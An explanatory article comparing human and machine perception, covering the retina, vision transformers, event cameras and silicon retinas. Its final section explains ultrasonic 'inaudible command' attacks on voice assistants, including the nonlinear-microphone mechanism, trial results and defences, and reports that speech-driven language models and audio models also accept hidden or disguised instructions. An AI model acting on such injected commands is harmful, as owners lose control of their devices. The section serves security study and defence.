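# Machine perception and human perception: what hardware, sensors and training each contribute

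## How signals become perception in people and machines

Perception turns physical signals from a system's surroundings into internal states that can guide what it does. In people, sense organs and neurons do this. In machines, cameras, microphones and other sensors convert signals into numbers, and a program on digital chips processes them. That program is now usually a neural network, a long chain of simple sums whose coefficients come from training on examples. Studies of animal visual cortex inspired convolutional layers, the parts of some networks that scan a picture for small patterns, according to The Next Web's *What's the difference between human eyes and computer vision?* (2021).

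Saying that a camera "sees" sounds like a claim about experience, so this section uses the more neutral verb *registers*. A feature is any pattern in the input that a system can use to tell cases apart, and a system registers a feature when its internal state or output varies reliably with that feature. A thermostat, for example, registers temperature. The verb leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

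A person and a machine facing the same scene can differ at five stages:

- The sensor converts a physical quantity such as light into a signal, a step called transduction. Sensors differ in what they respond to, over what range and how often.
- Encoding is the way the system samples, compresses and arranges that signal, including any wiring fixed before learning starts.
- Training (in people, experience) sets the strength of the connections that remain adjustable.
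- Arithmetic covers how the system carries out its operations: in whole steps or continuously, with what precision, with how much noise.
- The material is the physical stuff that does all this, such as transistors or living cells.

An experimenter can often change one stage of a machine's perception and hold the rest fixed, for instance by running the same network on two kinds of chip. Nobody can do that with a brain, so it is much harder to tell which stage is responsible when a person and a machine give different answers.

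### A pedestrian at dusk: the eye and brain

Suppose a woman in a red coat steps off the kerb at dusk as a driver approaches. Light from the coat passes through the driver's lens and lands on the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Its photoreceptors contain pigments called opsins, which absorb light between about 380 and 700 nanometres, according to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*. The paper also reports that human vision is sensitive down to a single photon and has a working range of roughly ten orders of magnitude.

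Of the eye's two kinds of photoreceptor, cones serve colour and fine detail in good light, and rods serve dim light. Kim, Mahroo and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal Ganglion Cells*, give about 120 million rods and 6 million cones, while *Mitochondrial Retinopathies* gives about 100 million and 3 million per retina. *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems* describes cones as about 100 times less sensitive than rods, so vision relies more on rods as dusk falls. All rods use the same pigment and cannot distinguish colours, which is why a red coat looks grey as the light fades. The centre of the fovea, the small pit in the retina used for looking directly at things, has no rods.

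The signal then travels through the optic nerve, whose fibres belong to about 1.2 million ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. There are around a hundred receptors for every fibre, though the ratio varies across the retina. In the outer retina as many as 200 rods can share one fibre, which pools faint light but loses detail, while the central fovea has nearly one fibre per cone. Kim and colleagues describe at least 18 types of ganglion cell, which extract contrast, colour, motion, flicker and other attributes in parallel, so the nerve carries these attributes rather than a smaller copy of the image. Many ganglion cells respond to light in a small central spot and stop firing when light hits the ring around it, so they detect local differences instead of overall brightness.

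The optic nerve carries much less information than the cones can transmit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that one cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 gigabits a second for 6 million cones. Ganglion cells communicate in spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses, and each spike carries about 2 bits. A million fibres firing 50 times a second therefore carry at most 100 megabits a second. Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, estimates that the nerve carries 10 megabits a second. The two figures are compatible because only strong stimulation produces 50 spikes a second, and at five spikes a second the same calculation gives 10 megabits.

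A spike is all-or-nothing, but it can come at any moment, and no clock makes all the cells fire together. Neighbouring receptors at the very centre of the fovea can connect to ganglion cells on opposite sides of it, and some of those cells have a much longer route to the optic nerve, which could put their signals out of sync. Bucci, Büttner and colleagues (2025), in *Synchronization of visual perception within the human fovea*, tracked 1,135 nerve fibres in tissue from ten human donors and found that the longer fibres are thicker and conduct faster. The extra speed only partly compensates for the longer route, but it keeps signals that start together within 2.5 milliseconds of each other when they leave the eye.

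People make about three saccades (fast jumps of gaze) every second, though when asked they typically report no more than 10 or 20 a minute. Each jump brings a new patch of the scene onto the fovea, and the whole street seems sharp to the driver.

Neurons are also noisy. Their responses vary when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, and neurophysiologists use this variation to separate signal from noise.

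Very little of the input guides behaviour. Zheng and Meister's best-known example is a typist who produces 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and about one bit per character (English is highly predictable), that comes to 10 bits a second. Their table lists higher values for some tasks, such as 30 to 50 bits a second for recognising objects, but a factor of five is small compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between input and behaviour. The figure measures what a person demonstrably uses for a task, and the nervous system registers a good deal more.

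### The same pedestrian: camera and network

A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive sites. Each site collects light during an exposure, and the electronics convert the result into a whole number, commonly from 0 to 255. Each pixel in the finished picture has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Cameras are noisy too, especially at dusk, when few photons reach each site and chance variation makes up more of the count. This noise enters at the sensor, but once the picture is a file, every copy of it is identical.

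Ordinary cameras deliver complete pictures, called frames, at fixed intervals, while event cameras signal brightness changes pixel by pixel. At 30 frames a second, frames arrive 33 milliseconds apart, and *Egocentric Event-Based Vision for Ping Pong Ball Trajectory Prediction* (Alberico, Cannici and colleagues, 2025) puts the worst-case delay at 66 milliseconds for perception alone, before any computing. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 90 centimetres in 66 milliseconds. People are not obviously faster. One of Bucci and colleagues' participants took between 218 and 250 milliseconds on average to press a button after a tiny flash, though that includes the decision and the finger movement.

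The next step depends on the network. The vision transformer is a convenient example. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, and its way of taking in images is common in vision-language models, which accept images or video together with text and answer in text.

1. The program cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of height *H* and width *W*, with patches *P* pixels on a side, gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² of them. For a picture 224 pixels square and patches 16 pixels square, *N* is 196. A distant pedestrian 32 pixels tall might occupy just two.
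2. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The program multiplies them by a table of learned coefficients and adds a second learned list that marks the patch's position. The result is a token, the unit that the rest of the network processes.
3. The tokens pass through 12 to 32 layers. In each, every token takes in information from every other token, in proportions that the network computes from their contents.
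4. An extra token, which began with no picture content, collects a summary. This is the network's representation of the picture, the list of numbers by which it stands for the input, and from it the network computes a score for each category, such as "pedestrian".

In the smallest of these models, a token is also 768 numbers long, so the second step need not lose any information. The eye, by contrast, compresses heavily before the brain receives any signal.

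The learned coefficients are the network's weights, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues' models had between 86 million and 632 million. Training starts from arbitrary values. The network scores labelled pictures, an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly, and this repeats over a very large number of pictures. With 1.3 million training images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, unless the researchers strongly constrained the training. With 14 million to 300 million, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks. Transformers needed more images because they have to learn from examples which patches lie next to each other, while convolutional networks have the two-dimensional layout of pictures built in.

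Even dividing an image into patches is a practical choice. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) made every pixel a token and still got strong results. But this takes much more computation, because a 224×224-pixel image then has 50,176 tokens instead of 196, and about 65,000 times as many pairs of tokens to relate.

People seem to get more of their wiring from the genome, but experience shapes it too. When researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, the animals' visual cortex partly rewired. Zheng and Meister calculate that a kitten which adapted perfectly would have acquired only about 2 bits of information, because it narrowed the range of expected orientations from 180 degrees to 40. This estimate covers only the general statistics of scenes, not learning what a pedestrian looks like. Still, it suggests that machines learn through training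 some of what people inherit in their wiring, so the division between "encoding" and "training" differs between the two.

In 2021 The Next Web contrasted the brain, where later areas send signals back to earlier ones, with artificial networks, where data mostly flows one way. In Zhaoping's theory, this feedback lets the brain query its early visual areas for the detail needed to resolve an ambiguity. The difference has since become less clear-cut. Google's Gemini models still receive video passively by default, at one frame per second, but several recent ones have an "agentic" mode in which the model goes back to chosen moments of a video and adjusts the frame rate and resolution to suit the question. Like a saccade, this fetches more detail where it is needed, though the mechanism is entirely different.

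### Program and chip

The trained network is a file of numbers plus instructions for combining them. An engineer can copy it to another computer and expect the same behaviour, apart from small rounding differences. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) explains that engineers design for this, keeping software and hardware as separate as they can so that one machine can do many jobs.

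Hardware and software are harder to separate in neuromorphic computers, which borrow physical mechanisms from nervous systems. Digital chips rely only on switches with two stable states, while neuromorphic ones also use randomness and continuously varying quantities. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) notes that a change to such a machine's configuration can count equally well as a new program or as a new physical system. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) goes further and denies that brains have any software to separate. People dispute that position, but in practice the kittens' learning was a change in their tissue, and no one has a file of what they learned.

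Substrate independence is the claim that a mental or computational process can run on any material, provided it is organised in the right way. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) gives the example of a general-purpose analog computer, which needs components that perform analog integration, whatever they are made of.

### Why a person may miss a feature

A machine that registers something people miss only sometimes has a sense they lack. People may miss a feature for three different reasons, and only one of them concerns the sense organ.

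People miss some signals because their sense organs do not respond to them. Human opsins absorb almost no light beyond about 700 nanometres, so a street lit only by an infrared lamp looks dark to a driver, while a suitable camera can record a pedestrian there clearly. Attention and practice do not help; the driver needs an instrument that shifts the signal into the visible range.

A signal can also fall below the threshold of notice, entering the nervous system without becoming something the person can report. It may be too faint or too brief, or it may be crowded out by its surroundings. A letter in the corner of the eye is legible on a blank background but illegible among other letters, and a pedestrian among parked bicycles may be hard to recognise for the same reason. Zhaoping describes a case in which people searched for one oddly tilted bar among many. All the bars were shown to the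 left eye except one irrelevant bar, which was shown to the right. People cannot perceive which eye a signal comes from, yet when the irrelevant bar lay 12 degrees from the centre, 75% of first saccades went to it. The primary visual cortex had registered a difference that the searchers were unaware of, and their eyes moved in response.

A person can sense a signal clearly without having learned to use it. Someone who cannot read Arabic sees every large, sharp stroke of an Arabic road sign but doesn't know what the words mean.

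Trying different remedies can show why a person misses a feature. If the person picks it up only after an instrument has converted it into a form the senses can detect, the sense organ was the limit. If magnification, extra contrast or slow motion is enough, the feature was below the person's threshold. If practice with feedback is enough, with the picture unchanged, the person lacked training. The results will sometimes be ambiguous, since practice may also lower a threshold, and failure to learn within an hour does not prove that a month of practice would not have helped.

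### Three senses of "predictable"

People who argue about whether machine perception is more predictable than human perception often mean different things by "predictable", and the answer depends on which meaning they use.

An artificial network's outputs can be more repeatable than a neuron's. If an engineer runs the same picture file through the same network on the same chip, with every operation in the same order, the scores will be identical. A retinal ganglion cell generally responds somewhat differently to two identical flashes of light.

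The rate at which a model samples video can lead to errors that people can foresee. Anyone who knows that a model receives one frame per second can work out that it may miss a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and back within half a second. *How does Gemini process videos?*, a blog post, quotes an older version of Google's documentation that warned about this problem with fast action.

It can also mean behaviour that follows from concepts people understand. A driver who brakes for pedestrians will also brake for one in a dinosaur costume, and we can predict this without testing it because a person in a costume is still a person. A braking network, however, might be trained on pictures that nearly always show pedestrians on zebra crossings, and come to rely on the stripes. The stripes would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated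 to the task. The network's behaviour could be perfectly repeatable, and engineers who knew about the shortcut could foresee many of its mistakes, but the concept "pedestrian" would be a poor guide to what it does on a street without a crossing.

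## Event cameras and the retina

Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness at that point has changed by a set proportion, rather than contributing to a frame. Event cameras use the same silicon as ordinary cameras, so comparing the two shows how much a machine's sensing and encoding can change without a change in material.

### From the silicon retina to the event camera

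Event cameras descend from the silicon retina, a chip that imitates the first layers of the vertebrate eye. *A silicon model of early visual processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) described a version with 48 × 48 pixels. Each pixel computed the logarithm of the light falling on it. A grid of resistors connecting the pixels smoothed their signals into a local average, and the chip output the amplified difference between each pixel's signal and that average. This output resembled that of bipolar cells, which pass signals from the eye's photoreceptors to its ganglion cells.

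The main practical problem was that transistors of the same design are never quite identical. Mahowald (1991) reported in *Silicon retina with adaptive photoreceptors* that these mismatches were about as large as the signals from realistic image contrasts. In the earlier chip's output, a faint edge became visible only after she subtracted the chip's response to a blank field. In her new version, each pixel also adapted slowly to its own average light level, which cancelled much of the mismatch and made the edge visible without subtraction.

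Like the retina, the event camera compares light with its recent level, but it omits the retina's comparison between neighbouring points. The Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Event Camera and Audio Sensors* traces the camera to a 64 × 64 pixel chip that Lichtsteiner and Delbruck presented in 2005. *A 128×128 120 dB 15 μs Latency Asynchronous Temporal Contrast Vision Sensor* (Lichtsteiner, Posch and Delbruck, 2008) is the better-known account, and describes a sensor whose pixels each measure relative changes in light independently and in continuous time.

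### The event rule

A pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event and compares it with the present value. It fires when the difference reaches a threshold *C*. Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno (2026), in *Event-Based Vision in Space*, give the rule in a form equivalent to

*L*(now) − *L*(last event) = *pC*

where *L* is the logarithm of brightness and *p* is +1 for brightening or −1 for darkening. Each event consists of the pixel's two coordinates, the time and *p*. It does not include the brightness itself.

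Say the brightness at one pixel rises from 100 to 150 and the threshold *C* is 0.2. The log change is ln(150/100) = 0.405, just over twice the threshold, so the pixel fires twice. It first fires when brightness passes 122, then stores the new value and fires again at 149. A rise from 10 to 15 also gives two events because the ratio is the same. A rise from 1,000 to 1,050 gives none, although it adds as much light as the rise from 100 to 150.

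Ratios are useful because the light reaching a pixel is roughly the illumination multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Brady, Schang and colleagues (2025) explain in *E-CHUM* that if the illumination stays constant for a moment, most changes in the sum come from edges moving across the view. A red coat passing a grey wall therefore triggers about the same number of events in sun and in shade.

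*Characterization of Event-Based Vision Sensors for High-Speed Optical Instrumentation* (2026) reports that in real pixels the light-sensitive circuit takes time to settle after a sudden change, so one step in brightness can set off a burst of events. The circuit settles more slowly in dim light. *Seeing through Light and Darkness* (2026) notes that pixels also fail to register changes that are too small. With the threshold *C* at 0.2, a rise in brightness from 100 to 120 triggers no event.

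### Frame camera, event camera and eye

*Fast Feature Field (F3)* (Das, Daniilidis and Chaudhari, 2025) compares event cameras with the retina. Its figures, together with Brady and colleagues' range for good frame cameras and Zhaoping's estimate for the optic nerve, give a rough comparison. Dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and weakest light a sensor can handle, and every 20 decibels (dB) multiplies the ratio by ten.

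| | Frame camera | Event camera | Human eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal resolution | 33 ms at 30 frames a second | under 0.1 ms | 10–30 ms |
| Dynamic range | 60–90 dB | 80–120 dB | about 140 dB |
| Data rate | fixed by pixel count and frame rate | about 50 million events a second on a typical robot | about 10 megabits a second |
| Still scene, fixed mounting | the same picture again and again | almost nothing | a changing signal, because the eye moves |

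The timing figure for event cameras needs the most caution. These cameras commonly stamp events to the nearest microsecond, but a precise timestamp does not mean that the pixel responded promptly. AIT's *Factsheet Area Chip TMPDIFF128*, which describes an Austrian 128 × 128 pixel chip, lists a delay of 15 microseconds at 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day, and a time resolution of 300 microseconds at 600 lux. *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* (2025) puts typical delays at tens to hundreds of microseconds in the laboratory and a few milliseconds in real conditions. Delay also depends on the camera's settings. *Event Vision Sensor* (2025) gives a few milliseconds in the normal mode and several to a few hundred microseconds in a noisier fast mode. Even a delay of a few milliseconds is good for a car at dusk. At 50 kilometres an hour, the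 car travels about 4 centimetres in 3 milliseconds, compared with the 90 centimetres it can travel during a frame camera's delay.

Sources disagree more about dynamic range. For event cameras, Capogrosso and colleagues give figures as high as 120–140 dB, while Das and colleagues give at most 120 dB. *Event Camera Guided Visual Media Restoration & 3D Reconstruction* (2025) gives 120 dB in its text and about 140 dB in its table. All agree that event cameras have a wider dynamic range than frame cameras. The pixels of a frame camera share one exposure time, so a setting that suits bright headlights leaves the pavement black, while each pixel of an event camera has its own reference level.

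Estimates of the eye's dynamic range vary from seven orders of magnitude (the 140 dB in the table) to ten in *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* and about fourteen in *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (Lewandowski, Marcireau and colleagues, 2026). The sources are probably measuring different things. Lewandowski and colleagues' figure covers all the conditions in which biological vision works, and they note that photoreceptors alone cannot span it, so the pupil, retina and brain have to adapt. An event camera's range, by contrast, applies within a single scene. Das and colleagues call the eye and the camera "comparable", which may overrate either one, depending on how much adaptation is allowed.

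*Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) says that an event camera's data rate depends on activity in the scene rather than the pixel count, so the cameras' reputation for producing little data does not always hold. On a moving robot, nearly every edge in view shifts across the sensor and triggers events. In a camera of 1,280 × 720 pixels, the position and sign of an event take 22 bits, so 50 million events a second come to 1.1 gigabits a second, even without timestamps. Uncompressed colour video of the same size, at 30 frames a second, takes about 0.66 gigabits a second. At that event rate, the event camera produces less data only if the frame camera has to match its timing, since video at 1,000 frames a second would need 22 gigabits a second. Brady and colleagues warn that at very high activity the readout can also overflow and lose events.

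In a still scene, a fixed event camera outputs almost nothing except noise. A woman standing still at the kerb produces the same output as an empty pavement, unless the system has kept a record of her walking there. People do not have this problem, partly because their eyes keep moving and partly because some ganglion cells keep firing under steady light. One engineering solution is the DAVIS, a sensor that outputs ordinary frames and events at the same time.

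### How much of the retina event cameras copy

Das and colleagues describe the retina as a three-layer circuit and say that event cameras emulate only the first layer, the rods and cones. The second layer has about 10 types of bipolar cell, and the third consists of the ganglion cells. About 40 other types of cell suppress irrelevant parts of the signal. Event cameras have no equivalent of these cells, which helps explain why they can send a hundred times as many bits as the optic nerve.

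Unlike the chip of 1988, the event camera doesn't compare neighbouring points, so in that respect it imitates the retina less closely. Fuller copies of the retina have also existed for a long time. Zaghloul and Boahen (2006) modelled 13 types of neuron on a chip whose outputs imitated the four types of ganglion cell that supply 90% of the fibres in the primate optic nerve. So today's event cameras are simple because engineers found simple designs practical, and mismatched transistors were a large part of what made fuller copies difficult.

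### Does more biology help?

Lewandowski and colleagues built a fuller silicon retina and then tested whether the additions were worth having. They used SCAMP-5, a chip with a small programmable analog processor at each of its 256 × 256 pixels. Their program works in three stages:

1. It subtracts a blurred, delayed copy of the image signal from a sharper one. Uniform areas largely cancel, leaving edges and movement.
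2. It adjusts its sensitivity to local contrast. The signal *V* follows *C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *gV*, where *I* is the input from the first stage, *C* is here an electrical capacitance and *g* is a leak. The leak grows with *V*², averaged over nearby pixels and recent moments. A steady input settles at *V* = *I*/*g*, so doubling a strong input less than doubles the response, while weak inputs keep almost their full effect.
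3. It feeds the result into two artificial neurons at each point, one for brightening and one for darkening. Each accumulates its input, leaks some of it away and fires on reaching a threshold.

The chip could do this only with compromises. It has no circuit suited to the many multiplications, and each pixel's six analog memory cells are too few, so the researchers merged pixels in blocks of four, which halved the resolution in each direction. Each analog operation also adds error. In ordinary indoor light the system ran at 100 to 200 steps a second, and its light sensors cover only about 60 dB, so the fuller retina lacks the speed and dynamic range that make event cameras attractive.

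The researchers used simulated data for the comparison because no large labelled collection of recordings from both sensors exists. They converted the same videos into noise-free events for each sensor and trained the same type of small network on each set. Loss measures error, so lower is better.

| Test | Standard events | Retina events |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the original video (loss) | 0.345 | 0.448 |
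| Predicting where people look (loss) | 0.799 | 0.695 |
| Share of time-and-pixel slots with an event, second test | 10.8% | 5.7% |

The retina events were 30% worse for rebuilding the video, as one would expect, since the first stage discards the overall brightness that the network has to recover. For predicting where people look (saliency prediction), they gave a 13% lower loss with about 47% fewer events. The two simulators fill in extra frames differently, but the advantage was still about 12% when both received identical video at 200 frames a second.

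It is less clear which biological feature accounts for the improvement. Switching off the contrast adjustment raised the loss only from 0.700 to 0.724, still well below that of standard events, but it raised the share of occupied slots from under 4% to 16.8%. This suggests that the adjustment mainly reduces the amount of data. All the reported variants kept the centre-and-surround subtraction, so its contribution was not measured.

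The result should also be discounted somewhat. The team tuned several of the retina model's settings by hand, while the standard events came from a simulator at its default threshold. Noise in a real SCAMP-5 could reduce the gain. The test may suit a retina unusually well because the correct answers were recordings of human gaze, which starts from what a human retina passes on. A robot that needs to read faded lettering might do better with the sensor that keeps more of the brightness.

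### Fitting events to standard networks

A standard vision network takes a full grid of numbers as input, but an event camera outputs a variable-length list of points scattered irregularly in space and time. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental mismatch in *A Comprehensive Survey on Event Camera Representation Learning*, and all the remedies they review involve trade-offs.

The simplest way to prepare events for a neural network is to add up those from a short interval into an "event frame", which any image network can process, but this loses the order of events within the interval. A time surface records when each pixel last fired. A voxel grid divides the interval into thin slices, which keeps more of the order, but most of its cells are empty. Das and colleagues count about 850 million cells a second for a high-definition camera with one-millisecond slices, about 95%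 of them zero. Other methods keep the events as separate points, join them into graphs or group them into tokens. These preserve the timing better but need specialised and often irregular computation. Spiking neural networks, whose units exchange spikes as neurons do, suit events naturally, though Capogrosso and colleagues find them harder to use and less standardised than ordinary deep learning.

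Das and colleagues address this by training a network to do the conversion. It learns to predict the next events from those of the past 20 milliseconds, which they argue requires information about the scene's structure and motion. The network skips the empty cells and produces an image that standard vision programs can process, with 32 channels instead of a colour picture's three. In high definition, the complete system estimates depth, motion or object categories 25 to 75 times a second. That is fast for this field, but it is still one estimate every 13 to 40 milliseconds, about the rate of ordinary video, from a sensor with sub-millisecond timing.

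The software in such a system creates the frames, which the sensor's silicon doesn't require. An ordinary camera delivers frames only because its designers put all the pixels on a common schedule. Using frames is a design choice that existing networks and large stores of ordinary video make convenient. When a video model fails because something happened between its frames, the failure is therefore caused by the sampling rather than the silicon. It is harder to say whether silicon can match the rest of the retina, since SCAMP-5 ran short of memory and precision while imitating a single class of bipolar cell.

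## Microphones that respond to inaudible ultrasound

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa carry out spoken commands, but their microphones also pick up ultrasound, which engineers meant to keep out. Ultrasound is sound above the upper limit of human hearing, about 20 kilohertz (kHz), or 20,000 vibrations a second. In 2017 two research groups showed that phones and smart speakers obeyed speech carried on ultrasound, which a person in the same room could not hear.

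### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

In a phone's microphone circuit, a thin membrane bends with the air pressure and produces a voltage, which an amplifier strengthens. A low-pass filter then removes everything above about 20 kHz, and a converter turns the rest into numbers, typically 44,100 or 48,000 times a second. In theory, ultrasound cannot get through. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, note that earlier work considered it impossible for such devices to receive voices above 20 kHz.

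That reasoning assumes that the membrane and amplifier are linear, meaning that twice the pressure gives twice the voltage and a pure tone comes out as the same pure tone. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer*, point out that no real recording device is perfectly linear. A better description of the output is

output = *As* + *Bs*²

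where *s* is the incoming sound, *A* is the ordinary gain and *B* is a small number that measures the departure from linearity. The first term dominates at normal volumes. The second grows with the square of the sound, so it matters more when the sound is strong.

Squaring creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) gives the example of two tones, at 25 kHz and 30 kHz. The square of their sum includes their product, which consists of tones at the difference and the sum of their frequencies, here 5 kHz and 55 kHz. It also includes the square of each tone, which adds 50 kHz and 60 kHz. The filter removes everything except the 5 kHz tone. People could easily hear a tone at that frequency in the air, but this one exists only inside the microphone circuit.

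Speech can come back in the same way. Suppose the strength of an ultrasonic tone rises and falls with a speech wave *m*, as in AM radio, so that *s* = (1 + *m*) cos(*ωt*), where *ω* sets the tone's frequency. Because cos² equals half of 1 + cos(2*ωt*), the squared term has one part at twice the original frequency, which the filter removes, and another part that passes through:

(*B*/2)(1 + 2*m* + *m*²)

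The middle term is a faint copy of the speech. The 1 is a constant voltage and makes no sound, and *m*² is distortion. The filter comes too late in the circuit to remove the copy, which is already in the audible range when it reaches the filter.

Zhang and colleagues tested both common types of microphone, and a 2 kHz signal carried on ultrasound reappeared at 2 kHz in the output of each. They also recorded a synthetic voice saying "Hey", once as ordinary sound and once through ultrasound, and scored how much each recording differed from the original. Speech recognisers can usually handle recordings that score below 8. The ordinary recording scored 3.1. The ultrasonic one scored 7.6, so it was much more distorted but still just under that limit.

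### The 2017 trials

Song and Mittal ran their tests in a closed meeting room of about 6.5 by 4 metres. An Android phone 3 metres from the loudspeaker responded to a command to turn on airplane mode in all 50 trials. An Amazon Echo 2 metres away responded to a command to add milk to a shopping list in 40 of 50 trials. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone.

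Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models of device with seven speech recognition systems, and nearly all of them responded. The models included laptops, a watch and a car, and the greatest working distance varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. The Apple devices are the most informative, because they all ran the same assistant, Siri:

| Device | Greatest distance for a command | Greatest distance for the wake word |
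|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| iPhone SE | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | no command worked | 2 cm |

The iPhone 4s recognised ultrasonic commands from more than 40 times as far away as the iPhone 6s. The versions of Apple's operating system also differed, but Zhang and colleagues attributed the variation mainly to audio hardware, and two iPhones of the same model gave similar results. Software had a smaller effect. On one iPhone SE, Siri recognised a command from 30 centimetres away, while voice search in Google's Chrome browser recognised it from 16 centimetres.

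The iPhone 6 Plus resisted inaudible ultrasound almost completely, and Zhang and colleagues cite its microphone as one that suppresses it well. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from the design of the microphone and its circuit, not from electronic hearing in general.

These conditions favoured the ultrasound, because the loudspeaker was powerful and the microphone faced it directly. When the researchers added background noise, an Apple Watch recognised the airplane-mode command every time at the noise level of an office, 80% of the time at café level and 30% of the time at street level. Distance was less of an obstacle. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) reached 25 feet (7.6 metres), limited only by the power of their amplifier.

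### What the assistant registers

A steady ultrasonic tone leaves only a constant voltage in the recording, so the assistant doesn't hear ultrasound as a bat does. When a command is sent by ultrasound, the assistant registers the words, but unless it has a special detector, it doesn't register that they arrived as ultrasound. It therefore responds as it would to a spoken command. This is an unwanted invariance, meaning that the system gives the same response to inputs that differ. A person in the room could easily tell the two commands apart because the ultrasonic one is inaudible.

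People cannot hear a command sent as ultrasound, but the assistant's microphone records it as audible sound, so anyone who plays back the recording can hear the command. Zhang and colleagues used playback to study devices such as the Echo, on which they could not install analysis software. However, the recording alone could mislead an owner, who would reasonably conclude that somebody had spoken. Showing that nobody had would take a microphone built to measure ultrasound.

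Designers overlooked this even though the underlying effect was already known. Engineers knew that amplifiers were non-linear, and according to Chen and colleagues, musicians first discovered the non-linearity of microphones and used it to synthesise sounds. In a recording, a little distortion affects only sound quality, but it becomes a security problem once the microphone controls a phone. Zhang and colleagues write that designers commonly assumed an attacker would have to use audible sound, which an alert user could detect.

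The behaviour is predictable in two of the three senses that matter for machine perception. It was repeatable, at least for the phone that responded 50 times out of 50, and anyone who knows about the squared term can foresee it. It isn't predictable in the third sense, from the ordinary concept of a voice command, because someone who thinks of a phone as doing what people say to it would not expect it to act when nobody has spoken.

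### Hardware and software defences

Zhang and colleagues proposed two hardware changes. Manufacturers could build microphones that suppress ultrasound before it is distorted, as the iPhone 6 Plus seemed to do. Or they could add a circuit that detects incoming ultrasound, calculates the speech it would produce and subtracts that speech from the signal.

Software defences look for signs that a recording came from ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", five ordinary and five ultrasonic, and it classified the remaining 14 correctly. This is very weak evidence, because only seven of the test recordings were ultrasonic, and a detector that missed a quarter of all attacks would still have about a 13% chance of catching all seven. Roy and colleagues developed a more principled method, called LipRead, which searches recordings for traces of non-linearity.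 The *m*² term above is one such trace, because ordinary speech does not contain a faint copy of its own square.

The traces depend on the microphone. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, recorded the same command 30 times on different devices and found that three of the features LipRead uses differed between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%. The method misclassified the ultrasonic command as legitimate on several phones, including the iPhone 14 Pro and Pixel 8 Pro. The variation between microphones that made some phones easier to attack in 2017 also makes a universal detector harder to build. Many smart speakers also restrict access to their audio, so outsiders can't easily add a detector.

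Ning and colleagues' alternative is a small resin cover that fits over the microphone. Its cavities resonate with sound between 16 and 40 kHz and absorb much of it before it reaches the membrane. The cover blocked over 93% of attempts from half a metre and all of them at longer distances, while the devices still recognised every ordinary command. The test's main weakness is that the success rates quoted for unprotected devices seem to come from earlier studies, so some of the blocked attempts might have failed without the cover. The researchers concede that such covers are bulky and could interfere with legitimate uses of ultrasound, such as detecting gestures.

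### Current phones and speech models

Eight years after the first demonstrations, manufacturers had not eliminated the problem. Ning and colleagues list all nine of their devices as susceptible, including the iPhone 16 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more directly by sending ultrasound through a tabletop to six phones, from the old Samsung Galaxy S6 to the much newer Galaxy S24 and Huawei Mate X6. The assistants woke up at a median rate above 89.8% and carried out commands at a median rate above 82.8%. An older technique woke the same phones at most 74% of the time, so part of the high rate reflects better attacks rather than worse microphones. These laboratory results do not show how often anyone attacks a phone this way in practice.

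Replacing the speech recogniser with a more capable model does not remove the weakness, because the speech is already in the signal when the model receives it. *Sirens' Whisper* reports that speech-driven large language models also accept inaudible instructions, including long ones, from ordinary consumer hardware. Attacks on such models could cause more harm, since the models may be able to do much more than turn on airplane mode.

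Another recent attack, AudioHijack, is easy to confuse with these. Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) gives success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 open audio models and describes the signals as undetectable by the human ear. But La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA* says people hear what seems to be the natural echo of a room. If so, a better microphone filter would not stop the attack, because listeners hear the sound but attach no importance to it, much as they might overlook a small change to an image within the visible range.

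### Using signals beyond human range on purpose

Engineers also use signals that people cannot sense. *Speak Silently With An Ultrasound Probe* (Papp, 2026) describes a prototype that uses ultrasound and machine learning to turn a person's silent tongue movements into speech. Ultrasound is the intended input here. The user can check the result fairly easily because they know what they were trying to say, but a bystander would have to ask them.

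The microphone's flaw can also protect private conversations. Chen and colleagues studied jammers that exploit it by filling nearby microphones with ultrasonic noise. Speech recognisers got about 30% of the words wrong without jamming, and nearly all of them wrong when a commercial jammer was pointed straight at the phone from a metre away. The protection largely disappeared once the angle exceeded 50 degrees, and someone relying on the jammer would not notice the difference. To address this, the researchers designed a bracelet that emits ultrasound in many directions.

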